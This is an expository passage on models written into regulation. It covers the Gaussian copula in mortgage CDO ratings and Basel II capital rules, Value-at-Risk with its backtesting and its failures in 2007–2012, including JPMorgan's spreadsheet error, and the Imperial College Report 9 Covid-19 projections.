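Regulators had written credit ratings into law, so the law depended on the rating agencies' assumptions. From 2002, US banks that held securitised bonds as investments needed $1.60 of capital for every $100 of an AAA tranche and $8 for every $100 of a BBB tranche. A bank with $100 million of BBB mortgage bonds therefore needed $8 million of capital. If a CDO created a $70 million AAA tranche from those bonds, a bank holding that tranche needed $1.12 million. Many investment managers could buy only bonds rated BBB or better, some because of regulation and others because of their own mandates.

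A private company's guess about correlation could thus cut a bank's legal obligation by four-fifths, and no public body had to approve it. The 2006 law that gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power over rating agencies also barred it from regulating their methods. Frank Raiter, who ran S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, puts the lack of SEC oversight first among the reasons the agencies misjudged the new mortgage products (*Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter*, 2010).

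The copula also entered the rules directly. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that writes international standards for bank capital, published its second accord, Basel II, in 2004. It let large banks estimate their own default probabilities and feed them into a formula for credit risk (market risk had separate rules). The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) derives the formula from the same one-factor model. Leaving out an adjustment for the length of the loan, it is:

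capital = LGD × Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × 3.09) ÷ √(1 − R)] − LGD × PD

PD is the probability of default, LGD is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults, and R is the correlation, which regulators set. The first term is the expected loss in a 1-in-1,000 bad year. The second term, which is subtracted, is the loss in an average year, which banks are supposed to cover from income and provisions. For mortgages, R is 0.15. With a PD of 2% and an LGD of 20%, the default rate in the bad year is 17.6%, so the bank needs capital of 0.20 × (17.6% − 2%) = 3.1% of the loan. If R were 0.3, it would need 6.3%.

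The Basel Committee said it chose this model so that the charge for a loan would depend only on that loan, not on the bank's other holdings. It considered any other approach too complex for most banks and supervisors. Gordy (2002) had proved that charges can be set this way only if a single factor drives all correlation and no loan makes up more than a tiny share of the total. Few banks meet both conditions. The committee calibrated the formula to well-diversified banks, left the others to their supervisors' judgement, and said that its choice implied no preference for this model over any other.

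The committee partly corrected one hidden assumption before the rules took effect. Tasche (2004), in *The single risk factor approach to capital charges*, pointed out that the draft formula treated the size of losses as independent of the number of defaults. In a housing slump both rise together, because the bank repossesses more homes and sells each for less. The committee then had banks report the loss given default (LGD) they would expect in a downturn instead of an average LGD. The correction is partial because banks make the estimate themselves.

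Basel II arrived too late to explain the mortgage boom. European banks began to apply it in 2007 and 2008, and it did not yet bind the big American banks when the crisis began. The formula is still in the Basel Committee's current standards, as the risk-weight functions in the chapter *IRB approach*, although regulators have since raised the correlation by a quarter for loans to large financial firms.

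### Why bankers kept a model they distrusted

Bankers used the copula even though some modellers were critical of it before the crisis. MacKenzie and Spears, two sociologists of finance, interviewed 29 banking modellers, or "quants", eight of them before the crisis. Five of those eight gave an opinion on the model, and four of the five were critical, including three who had helped to develop it. One called it "not a model but an elaborate interpolation".

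Quants' main complaint was that the model could not match the market prices of all tranches with a single correlation, even though a pool of loans should have the same correlation whichever tranche is being priced. They always had to put in a higher correlation for the most senior tranche than for the middle ones. They called this the correlation skew and took it as proof that the model was wrong.

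Quants kept using the Gaussian copula because the rest of the bank depended on it. Traders at different firms compared complicated CDOs by quoting the correlation that each price implied, which worked only if both sides used the same model. Risk controllers also used the copula, and judged a trader's position safe if the offsetting trades matched their own calculation. A quant with a better model would have made the right offsetting trades, seen them lose money for years while everyone else priced with the copula, and faced questions from the risk department throughout.

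Traders' strongest reason to keep using the Gaussian copula was their pay. If a trader sells a ten-year deal for 100 and the model values it at 95, the bank books a profit of 5 that day if its auditors accept the valuation, and the trader's bonus for the year reflects it. If the auditors reject the valuation, the bank books a tenth of the profit each year, and most traders will have left before all of it is booked. After the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001, auditors wanted evidence for such valuations, and banks could provide it by using a market-standard model. JPMorgan developed the version that became standard. It valued its own trades another way at first, but switched about a year later because everyone else had.

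These interviews come from investment banks' derivatives desks, which mostly traded CDOs of corporate debt, not from the rating agencies. They still refute the idea that the whole industry was naive about the model. They also show that telling experts about a fault may achieve nothing if each of them would lose by acting on it alone.

### The correlation crisis of May 2005

The copula failed publicly two years before the mortgage crisis. Hedge funds had been selling insurance on the lowest tranches of corporate-debt indices and buying it on the middle tranches. The two positions offset each other if the credit of all companies got slightly better or worse together, but not if only one or two companies got into trouble. A single default can hurt the lowest tranche, while it takes several to hurt the middle one.

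On 5 May 2005 S&P cut General Motors and Ford to junk status in an otherwise healthy economy. One large fund apparently began to close its position, which pushed prices against every other fund with the same trade, and they rushed to close theirs too. On some days the standard models stopped working because no correlation value could reproduce market prices. Several hedge funds and some banks took large losses, but none failed spectacularly and the press barely noticed. MacKenzie and Spears found no major change in modelling practice afterwards.

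The episode was an indirect warning about mortgages. It involved corporate debt, and the damage came from correlation falling, whereas the mortgage ratings later failed because the assumed correlation was too low. It did show that correlation can change suddenly and that a figure from a quiet period may not last. Moody's adopted the copula for its mortgage CDOs the next month, although Witt preferred his own model. That same month, the Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, warned that tranched products might concentrate risk in unexpected ways and that investors relied heavily on the products' ratings.

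### Whether the formula caused the crisis

The best-known criticism of Li's formula is the journalist Felix Salmon's magazine article *Recipe for Disaster* (2009). Salmon argues that the formula made it possible to turn almost anything into an AAA bond, and that the CDO market grew from $275 billion in 2000 to $4.7 trillion in 2006 as a result. In his account, managers who could not follow the mathematics trusted a single correlation number, drawn from less than ten years of prices during a housing boom.

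MacKenzie and Spears reply that Salmon blames the wrong people. The agencies mostly used older models related to Li's and took their correlations from judgement and default records, not from market prices. The desks that used Li-style copulas every day sometimes lost around $1 billion, which is a bad loss but one a global bank can survive. The ruinous losses came from CDOs of mortgage securities: $34 billion at Citigroup, $33 billion at the insurer AIG, $26 billion at Merrill Lynch and $22 billion at UBS. Other departments often handled those products and did little modelling of their own. A senior figure at one firm that managed such CDOs gave MacKenzie a blank stare when asked which correlation model the firm had used.

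Incentives explain much of the error in the ratings that the formula does not. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and Senator Carl Levin told a U.S. Senate hearing in April 2010 that the three big agencies had doubled their revenues between 2002 and 2007. Because the rating methods were public, banks could also design products to fit them. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the pools with the highest yields, and so generally the highest risk, that would still support a large AAA tranche. This added a feedback error to the assumption error, because once ratings determined who could buy a bond, bankers searched for the loans whose risk the model underestimated most.

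The underlying mortgages were also getting worse, and Witt attributes the failure to this decline, which the models did not capture. He maintains that the standards of Moody's CDO models did not decline systematically, though he concedes that the switch to the copula may have lowered them for CDOs of highly rated bonds. The formula supports his explanation more than critics of the copula tend to admit, because a wrong default probability can do even more damage than a wrong correlation. If the correlation in the earlier example stays at 0.1 but the true default probability is 10% instead of 2%, the default rate in the 1-in-1,000 year rises from 13% to 37%, and the chance that losses exceed 20% rises from 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 16.

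Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, name overreliance on models that missed economy-wide correlation as a main cause of the ratings' failure, though they describe their evidence for this as anecdotal. They also found that tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, which suggests that some issuers had shopped around for the most lenient agency. But more than 80% of tranches had two or three ratings, which leaves less room for shopping.

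The copula probably helped lenders sell bad mortgages, though it did not cause them to make the loans. By the mid-2000s CDOs were buying virtually all the BBB mortgage tranches, and with realistic correlations those CDOs could not have issued such large AAA tranches. Kai Gilkes, who had spent ten years at rating agencies, told Salmon that if the agencies had included a cushion for falling house prices, they "would have never rated a single mortgage-backed CDO".

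Correcting the number at only one agency would have achieved much less. When Moody's tightened its standards for commercial mortgages at the start of the crisis, issuers went to its competitors, and its market share fell, as Witt recalls it, from 75% to 25%. The outcome would have changed only if all three agencies had corrected their models or regulators had stopped relying on them.

### Which checks could have found the fault

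Reproducing the model's results was easy but did not help catch the error. S&P let anyone download its CDO software, and banks reran it constantly to make sure their deals would pass. The software was open from the start, unlike the public debt study, which lacked that openness for three years, but this mainly helped the people who were gaming the ratings.

A rating agency could have run a robustness check in an afternoon. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.3 makes the example tranche nearly 200 times as likely to lose money, and no data existed to rule out the higher value. The agency could then have published the rating under both values, or given AAA only to tranches that qualified under both. Moody's began publishing sensitivity scores of roughly this kind after the crash.

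The most direct test would have been to examine the securities and loans underlying the CDO and check whether the assumptions at the two levels were consistent. Witt proposed a small study of this kind in 2005, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. His superiors approved it, but a contractual dispute kept Moody's from buying the software. His group had about 80 analysts, no research staff, and a workload growing by half each year. Validation against real events was not an alternative, because an agency cannot wait long enough to learn whether a 1-in-30,000 event happens more often than predicted.

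Experts found the general weaknesses of the copula in time, but the industry ignored them. Paul Wilmott, a specialist in financial mathematics, wrote in 1998 that correlations between financial quantities were "notoriously unstable". Darrell Duffie, a Stanford professor who sat on an academic advisory committee at Moody's, regularly told banks that the model was unsuitable for valuation or risk management. Li himself said in 2005 that very few people understood the model's essence.

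The specific error, a correlation for mortgage securities that was far too low, was found late. In September 2007 Eric Kolchinsky, who then ran Moody's ratings of mortgage CDOs, learned that a colleague's team was about to downgrade mortgage securities on a large scale. He feared he would have to keep rating new CDOs as if nothing had happened. Witt, by then in another department, took the concern to the head of credit policy, who immediately ordered that new ratings account for the coming downgrades. A few weeks later Moody's moved Kolchinsky to a different subsidiary.

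## Errors that appear once a model becomes a rule: Value-at-Risk

Banks that traded shares, bonds and currencies had years of daily prices, whereas the rating agencies had almost no data on how mortgage securities default together. From the early 1990s, banks used these prices to calculate Value-at-Risk, or VaR, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, it should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. Banks first used VaR to limit the risks their own traders took. In 1996 regulators based a capital requirement on it, which gave banks a reason to want a low VaR.

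### From a daily report to a capital rule

Banks most often calculate VaR by historical simulation. A bank takes its current positions and works out how much they would have gained or lost on each of, say, the last 500 trading days. The fifth-worst result is roughly its 99% VaR. Alternatively, a bank can assume that gains and losses follow a normal distribution and multiply their standard deviation by 2.33.

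The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) explains how these figures became law. Banks could use their own models if they calculated VaR every day at the 99% level, for losses over ten trading days, from at least a year of data. Their capital had to cover the previous day's VaR or three times the average of the last 60 days, whichever was higher. To get a ten-day figure they could multiply the one-day figure by the square root of ten. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of $10 million therefore needed:

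capital = 3 × √10 × $10 million ≈ $95 million

US regulators published their version in the Federal Register (1996) and made it compulsory from January 1998 for banks with significant trading risk.

Many banks objected that the multiplier of three was too high, and some said their models were precise enough to need none. The committee answered that extreme price moves are more common than the normal distribution implies, that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly, and that models cannot capture exceptional events well. The committee therefore knew the main weaknesses of VaR from the start and used the multiplier as a safety margin against them. But it gave no calculation for the figure of three, so it was unclear whether the margin was large enough.

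The square-root rule, which multiplies a one-day VaR by the square root of ten to get a ten-day VaR, adds more uncertainty. It is exact only if daily returns are normal, independent and equally volatile, but they meet none of these conditions. Daníelsson estimates in *The Emperor has no Clothes* (2001) that for a one-day VaR of $1 million, a ten-day VaR of $1.5 million or $6 million is as plausible as the $3.2 million the rule gives.

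### What VaR leaves out

Suppose a bond has a 4% chance of defaulting and losing 100, and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95% VaR is zero, because 96% of the time it loses nothing. If a portfolio holds two such bonds that default independently, the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, which is more than 5%, and the chance that both default is 0.16%. The portfolio's 95% VaR is therefore 100.

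A bank that puts 200 into one of these bonds reports no risk, while a more careful bank that splits the money reports a VaR of 100. Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, avoids this problem.

| Holding | 95% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in one bond | 0 | 80 |
| 200 in one bond | 0 | 160 |
| 100 in each of two bonds | 100 | 103 |

A risk measure is subadditive if the risk it assigns to two portfolios combined is never more than the sum of the risks it assigns to each. Expected shortfall is always subadditive. VaR is subadditive when returns follow the normal distribution or a closely related one, so the problem rarely arises for a portfolio of ordinary shares and currencies. It arises with bonds that can default and with options, where losses are rare but large.

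VaR also does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. If a portfolio's VaR is $1 million, its worst loss could be $1.1 million or $100 million. A bank can legally exploit this by using options to move possible losses from just inside the 1% line to far outside it, which lowers its reported risk but increases its worst possible loss. This is the simplest form of feedback error, because a bank has little reason to arrange its trades this way until someone limits its VaR.

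### The backtest and its green zone

Regulators built a check into the rule. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), a bank compares each day's trading result with the one-day VaR it calculated beforehand. A loss larger than VaR is an exception. Every quarter the bank counts its exceptions over about the last 250 trading days, and the count determines the multiplier.

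| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3 |
| 5–9 | Yellow | 3.4 to 3.85, unless the bank can justify its model |
| 10 or more | Red | 4, and the bank must improve its model |

An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average and stays in the green zone 89% of the time. Now take a model that covers only 98% of days, so that losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should. The probability of exactly *k* exceptions is:

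P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. The probabilities of zero to four exceptions are 0.6%, 3.3%, 8.3%, 14.0% and 17.7%, so the faulty model lands in the green zone in 43.9% of years. It reaches the red zone in only 3% of years.

The committee published these probabilities itself and pointed out that a stricter threshold would catch more bad models but also penalise more good ones. It preferred an imperfect rule to leaving everything to supervisors' judgement. With four years of results and zones drawn on the same principle, the faulty model would pass only about 10% of the time, but a bank could then use it for years before anyone had grounds to object.

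The calculation also assumes that exceptions on different days are independent. In a crisis they come in runs.

### Exceptions in 2007 and 2008

The first large test came in the third quarter of 2007, when trading in mortgage securities largely stopped. Risk magazine's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* gives the number of exceptions at five banks. Some of the banks report at the 95% level, where about three exceptions a quarter are normal.

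| Bank | Level | Exceptions | Expected in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3 |

*Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (Jorion, 2009) reports that UBS had 29 exceptions in 2007. An accurate model would produce ten or more in only about 0.03% of years. Lehman had exactly as many as an accurate model would produce, yet it went bankrupt a year later. The magazine article *Exceptions to the rule* concluded that exceptions could not be used to predict which banks would fail.

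In *The risk of value-at-risk*, a survey of major banks, Campbell reported that exceptions "soared" in 2008. The best evidence on their timing comes from daily figures that five large US banks gave the Federal Reserve. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found that from June 2007 all five banks' losses exceeded their VaR significantly more often than 1% of the time, and that the exceptions clustered. Yet over the whole period from the early 2000s, four of the five had exception rates statistically indistinguishable from 1%, because nearly all their exceptions fell in the crisis and the long quiet period before it brought the average down.

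Before the crisis, the banks had made the opposite error and overstated their risk. Their VaR was roughly twice the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days, partly because they counted fees and commissions in their daily results. UBS had recorded no exceptions since 1998, although an accurate model would have produced about twenty over that period. The backtest does not penalize banks for having too few exceptions, so supervisors saw green results year after year from models that did not fit the data. O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017), in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk*, found that banks' figures became too cautious again once the crisis had passed.

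### How a shared model can change the market

Seven academics, most of them at the London School of Economics, had warned in May 2001 that regulating with VaR could itself cause trouble. The argument in Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001), in *An Academic Response to Basel II*, runs as follows:

1. Market risk comes partly from the people who measure it. Prices swing because people buy and sell, so a forecast that changes how they trade also changes the swings. A weather forecast has no such effect on the weather.
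2. In calm periods traders have different views and positions, and their trades largely cancel out. Models estimated on those periods work reasonably well.
3. Banks with similar models and similar data see their VaR rise together when a shock comes.
4. A bank that no longer has enough capital for its VaR must raise more or sell assets. Raising capital in a crisis is slow or impossible, so it sells.
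5. Other banks that would normally buy at low prices face the same requirement, so there are few buyers.
6. The sales push prices down and make them more volatile, VaR rises again, and banks have to sell more.

VaR is therefore least reliable in a crisis, and the capital rule can turn a fall in prices into a crash that would not otherwise have happened.

Suppose ten banks each hold $1 billion of the same shares and have just enough capital to meet a requirement based on VaR. If daily volatility rises from 1% to 2%, VaR doubles, and a bank that cannot raise capital has to sell half its shares. If none of the ten can raise capital, they must find buyers for $5 billion of shares at the same time.

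The first two premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the third and fourth, that banks' models react alike and that the requirement forces sales. The 1996 formula gives some reason to doubt the fourth, because it averages VaR over 60 days. If VaR doubles overnight, the capital charge rises by only a sixtieth of its old level each day. A bank's internal limits on its traders usually apply to today's VaR and can force sales much sooner, but banks set those limits themselves and would have had them without the regulation.

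The two historical examples in the 2001 response are better evidence that institutions sell together in a crisis than that VaR rules contribute to it. In October 1998 the dollar fell from 131 to 112 yen in two days as banks and hedge funds abandoned the same popular trade. In October 1987 many institutions used portfolio insurance, a strategy of selling as prices fall, and tried to sell at the same time. But the VaR capital rule did not exist in 1987, and in 1998 many of the sellers were hedge funds, which it did not cover.

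The first version of *The Emperor has no Clothes* (Daníelsson, 2000) said it was "yet unknown" whether regulation makes crises worse, and that banks might behave differently from one another because each built its own model. The September 2001 version dropped this caution and cited new theoretical work in which simulated markets with a VaR rule had lower prices, fewer buyers and longer-lasting shocks. The simulations showed that a VaR rule could have these effects, but not how strong they were in real markets.

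The evidence from the crisis is mixed. The VaR figures of the five US banks did rise together, as the third premise predicts. O'Brien and Szerszen attribute this mainly to slow adjustment at all five banks, not to immediate reactions to the same market moves. At two of the banks, VaR rose very slowly throughout the crisis despite continuing large losses. Figures that moved so little seem unlikely to have forced a wave of sudden sales, although banks certainly sold for other reasons, such as losing access to short-term loans.

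The same study tested models that respond faster to recent volatility. They had fewer exceptions in the crisis, and the exceptions did not cluster. Such a model would have served each bank better, but if all banks had used one, their VaR figures would have jumped together, and the feedback argument depends on such simultaneous jumps. An improvement that passes every backtest can therefore make the rule more dangerous for the market as a whole.

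### Was VaR misused?

Defenders of VaR say critics judged it by a standard it was never meant to meet. Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on the subject, calls it a misconception to treat VaR as a worst-ever loss. VaR measures how widely results normally vary, and losses should exceed it regularly. A bank that lost a great deal in 2008 may have measured its risks correctly but taken too many of them and been unlucky.

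There is good evidence that VaR was useful for daily control. Before the crisis, the US banks' VaR figures were too high on average but still helped to predict how volatile the next day's results would be. Daníelsson accepted that risk models are reliable in stable periods and useful inside banks. He objected to their use in regulation, arguing that a bank expects its daily loss to exceed its 99% VaR two or three times a year, so such a loss does not indicate whether the bank is close to bankruptcy.

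This defence shifts the blame from the measure to the rule, because the Basel Committee wanted a cushion against losses "over an extended period of time" but based it on a figure for an ordinary bad day. In the terms used for the traffic model, this is out-of-scope use, and the multiplier of three was the only adjustment for the difference in purpose.

Some of the worst losses came from more ordinary errors in assumptions. UBS lost $19 billion on mortgage securities in 2007. Its risk system had treated AAA tranches as if they were AAA corporate bonds, even though the tranches' ratings depended on the rating agencies' correlation assumptions. This error would have hurt UBS even if no other bank had used VaR.

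The models could also go wrong without a crisis. Daníelsson tested common methods on single assets during the 1990s, which is easier than measuring the risk of a whole bank. Losses were supposed to exceed one popular model's estimate on 1% of days. For the S&P 500 share index, they did so 0.91 times as often as intended when the model used 2,000 days of data, and 1.46 times as often when it used 300. For Hong Kong shares, the ratio was about two with either window.

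### The warning of 2001 as a test

The academics sent their response to the Basel Committee on 31 May 2001, while the committee was still holding its public consultation on Basel II. The introduction ended with the words "Reconsider before it is too late." Besides the feedback argument, the academics said that VaR ignores the size of extreme losses, that standard models underestimate how often assets fall together, that rating agencies were inconsistent and unregulated, and that capital rules tied to measured risk would encourage lending in booms and restrict it in recessions.

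The committee went ahead with Basel II. It had not proposed to change the market-risk rules, and the full text of June 2006 still contained the 1996 amendment, as the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2011) records. The committee made one improvement in July 2005, when it required some banks to hold extra capital for defaults that VaR missed. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5* (2014), whose first author also signed the 2001 response, says that people early on "brushed aside" the objections to VaR as less relevant in practice.

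That later paper also says the 2001 authors were "spot on", which slightly overstates their record. The crisis tested their claims about the older VaR rule, but Basel II came too late for it to test their claims about the new credit rules. Their criticisms of VaR as a measure held up well, as did their warning about rating agencies. Their boldest claim, that VaR rules can cause crashes, remains plausible but unproven. At least one error, VaR's failure to capture extreme losses, was found in time to correct it but was ignored.

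The response was also easy to ignore, partly because it deliberately discussed concepts rather than the details of implementation. It named better statistical tools but gave no replacement formula, so a regulator who agreed with all of it would still have had to design the new rule. It also gave no estimate of how much capital banks would lack in a crisis. Daníelsson's own alternatives were to return to crude capital ratios or to make banks insure one another, and either would have meant abandoning years of work that the industry had asked for.

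The committee eventually changed its position on several points. In 2010 it asked a group of researchers to review the academic evidence, and published the result as *Messages from the academic literature on risk measurement for the trading book* (2011). By then it had conceded that most banks' trading losses in the crisis were significantly higher than the minimum capital the old rules required.

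### Stressed VaR

In July 2009 the committee announced its first fix, a second VaR calculation. Banks had to apply their current positions to a year of severe losses, such as 2008, and hold capital for this "stressed" VaR on top of the ordinary one. They also had to hold capital against defaults and downgrades of the bonds they traded, and most securitised products lost their lighter capital treatment. Banks had until the end of 2011 to comply.

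Stressed VaR raises capital in calm periods and weakens the feedback loop. If a bank's ordinary VaR is 10 and its stressed VaR is 20, a shock that doubles the ordinary VaR raises the total by a third, from 30 to 40. Under the old rule, the requirement would have doubled. One of the committee's stated reasons for the change was that the requirement would swing less with the economic cycle. The academics had asked for much the same in 2001.

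Stressed VaR, like ordinary VaR, does not measure the size of extreme losses. The FSA, Britain's regulator at the time, had already called for a "fundamental review" of the rules for trading, and in December 2011 the Bank of Canada (2011) was still listing weaknesses for that review to fix.

### JPMorgan's new model in 2012

JPMorgan, one of the largest US banks, approved a faulty VaR model at the end of January 2012. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare cash, had built up an enormous position in credit derivatives in London and had gone over its VaR limit earlier that month. The new model cut the portfolio's reported VaR by half, which brought the office back under its limit without it having sold anything. The traders kept adding to the position, which lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

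JPMorgan's own investigation, published in January 2013, found that the new model ran on a chain of spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum instead. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, the spreadsheet gave a change of 2 ÷ 10 = 20% instead of 2 ÷ 5 = 40%. The error halved every change, and so halved the volatility calculated from those changes.

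The bank's model review group was responsible for catching such problems, but it approved the model after limited testing while the investment office was pressing for a quick decision. The developer had never built a VaR model. In May 2012 the bank returned to the old model, which raised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from the published $67 million to $129 million.

The spreadsheet fault is a calculation error, and a reviewer who rebuilt the figures from the raw data would probably have found it. The Basel Committee had given a wrong divisor as an example of a fault that backtesting might reveal, though a backtest would have needed months of losses to do so. The error got through so easily because of the limit. The office needed a lower VaR, so nobody there had a reason to look hard for a mistake that produced one, whereas they would have quickly caught a mistake that doubled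 it.

The bank's investigators could not say how much of the fall in VaR came from the spreadsheet's wrong divisor and how much from the new method. A US Senate inquiry, quoted in *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, found that the new model "effectively masked the significant changes in the portfolio". It also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's various risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Managers mostly excused these breaches or raised the limits. A correct VaR would have added one more warning to the several that the bank was already ignoring.

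### Expected shortfall and the rules in 2026

The committee proposed in 2012 to replace VaR with expected shortfall, and settled on the 97.5% level. The change makes almost no difference for normally distributed results, since the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases is 2.34 standard deviations and the 99% VaR is 2.33. The two measures differ when extreme losses are large. A bank that uses options to push its losses into the worst 1% of cases no longer benefits, because those losses now count towards the average.

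The committee noted in its own consultation that expected shortfall is harder to backtest than Value-at-Risk, because a bank has to judge the average size of a few rare losses and not just count them. Estimates of expected shortfall are also imprecise. When O'Brien and Szerszen calculated it for the US banks, it was reasonably close to actual losses before the crisis but understated them during it.

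The final standard, which the committee published in 2016 and revised in 2019, therefore uses expected shortfall to set capital requirements but still checks models by counting VaR exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* now applies the check to each trading desk as well as to the whole bank. A desk loses permission to use its model if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level. This test is lenient on its own. According to the committee's 1996 probabilities, a desk whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should would pass in 99.8% of years.

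Countries have been slow to apply the standard. The committee first set a start date of January 2019, then moved it to 2022 and later to 2023. Canada and Japan introduced the rules in 2024. US regulators proposed to begin in July 2025 but had not issued a final rule by then. The European Union then postponed its start to January 2027 so that its banks would not face stricter rules than their American competitors. Britain chose the same date but gave banks that use their own models a further year. In 2026, banks in the EU and Britain that use their own models still calculate their trading capital from ordinary and stressed VaR.

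## Decisions under time pressure: pandemic models

Bank regulators have spent more than a decade replacing VaR, but in March 2020 the British government had only days to decide how to respond to Covid-19, and infections were doubling faster than its scientific advisers believed. The best-known model it used came from Imperial College London. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if neither governments nor the public did anything to slow the epidemic. On 16 March, the day Imperial published the report, the prime minister asked people to avoid non-essential contact, and a week later he ordered a lockdown. Outside researchers checked the model over the following year, too late to affect either decision.

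### How the simulation works

An individual-based model follows simulated people one at a time, whereas simpler epidemic models track only totals, such as the number of people infected. The Imperial group adapted one it had built for pandemic influenza. It works roughly like this:

1. The program fills a map of the country with simulated people and uses census and other data to give them ages, households, schools and workplaces.
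2. It infects some of them from early January 2020. The group adjusted the number of early infections until the simulation matched the deaths recorded by 14 March.
3. Each infectious person may infect others at home, at school or work, or at random in the community. About a third of infections happen in each of these settings.
4. On average, 4.4% of infected people go to hospital and 30% of those need critical care, where half of them die. The risks rise steeply with age.
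5. A policy changes people's contacts. Under household quarantine, for example, half of the affected families comply, cut their contacts in the community by 75% and double their contacts at home.

Chance decides who infects whom, so two runs with different random numbers give slightly different epidemics.

Two inputs matter most for judging the results. The first is the basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. The group set R0 at 2.4, based on the early outbreak in Wuhan, and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. The second is the share of infected people who die, which the group put at 0.9%, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%.

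The headline figure needs no supercomputer. The simulation infects 81% of the population, and Great Britain has about 65 million people:

0.81 × 65 million × 0.009 ≈ 470,000 deaths

That is close to the simulation's 510,000. The plausible range for the death rate gives anything from about 210,000 to 740,000.

### What Report 9 told the government

Comparing policies required the simulation. The report distinguished mitigation, which slows an epidemic while immunity builds up, from suppression, which pushes the reproduction number below 1 so that cases fall. Hospitals could provide at most about 5,000 critical care beds.

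| Policy in Great Britain, with R0 = 2.4 | Deaths | Peak demand for critical care |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 510,000 | More than 30 times capacity |
| Best mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine their households, shield the over-70s | About 250,000 | At least 8 times capacity |
| Isolation, quarantine and distancing for everyone | 85,000–98,000 | About twice capacity |
| The same, plus closing schools and universities | 8,700–39,000 | Within capacity |

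The last two rows cover two years, with distancing and closures switched on and off according to the number of new critical care cases. With all four measures, distancing would have to be in force for about three-quarters of that time. The report concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

The group had changed its view only in the previous few days, because of new hospital data. Planners had assumed half as much demand for critical care until they saw what was happening in Italy and in British hospitals. The NHS had also become more certain about how many beds it could add.

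Ferguson and colleagues stated the limits of their work. They called the no-action case unlikely, because frightened people would change their behaviour without being told to. They did not consider economic or ethical implications, and they warned that nobody had ever tried such disruptive measures for so long. They also did not model the lockdown that Britain adopted a week later, which kept many people from their workplaces and so went further than any of their scenarios.

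### Five days or three

The report's value for R0 was probably too low. If everyone passed the virus on exactly 6.5 days after catching it, the average interval the group assumed, the doubling time would be:

doubling time = 6.5 × ln 2 ÷ ln R0

An R0 of 2.4 gives 5.1 days, and an R0 of 3.5 gives 3.6 days. The group used a doubling time of five days for the early infections it fed into the simulation. Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, suggest that the real figure in early March might have been around three. Over two weeks the difference is large:

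- doubling every five days: 2^(14/5) ≈ 7 times as many cases
- doubling every three days: 2^(14/3) ≈ 25 times as many cases

Suppose 200 patients are in critical care and there are 5,000 beds. If the number of patients doubles every five days, the beds fill in 23 days; if it doubles every three, they fill in 14. Report 9 estimated that a new restriction takes two to three weeks to affect hospital numbers. A government that assumes a five-day doubling time would therefore think it had a few days to decide, even if the true doubling time were three days and it had already run out of time.

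The same error has little effect on projected total deaths without action, which rise only from 410,000 to 550,000 as R0 goes from 2.0 to 2.6, because a fast epidemic and a somewhat slower one both eventually infect most of the population. The model was therefore much more useful for deciding whether the government should act than for deciding how soon.

It also overestimated what action would achieve, because a faster epidemic infects more people before restrictions begin. On 25 March Neil Ferguson, who led the group, told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 with the lockdown in place. By 1 July England alone had recorded about 48,000.

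Other advisers made the same mistake. On 16 March, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the UK government in a crisis, still estimated the doubling time at five to six days. A week later, it estimated three to four days for critical care patients. Ordinary validation against hospital data had revealed the wrong assumption within about a week. The government acted almost at once, but infections that double every three days grow fivefold in a week.

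### The quarrel over the code

Public criticism focused on the software. Ferguson had written on Twitter in March that the code was thousands of undocumented lines, more than 13 years old. Imperial rebuilt the program with Microsoft and the software platform GitHub and published the new version, CovidSim, in late April, but did not release the original. Programmers found CovidSim badly organised and complained that two runs with the same settings could give different answers, which should not happen even in a simulation that uses random numbers. Some argued that the government should disregard its results entirely.

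These complaints were reasonable, given that the software had influenced the response to a national emergency. Untidy code is hard for outsiders to read and therefore to correct. But the critics had not shown that a fault in the code changed the report's conclusions. When Rice and colleagues ran CovidSim repeatedly with different random numbers, total deaths varied by around 5% and the timing of the peak by about five days. The uncertainty in the death rate alone was many times larger.

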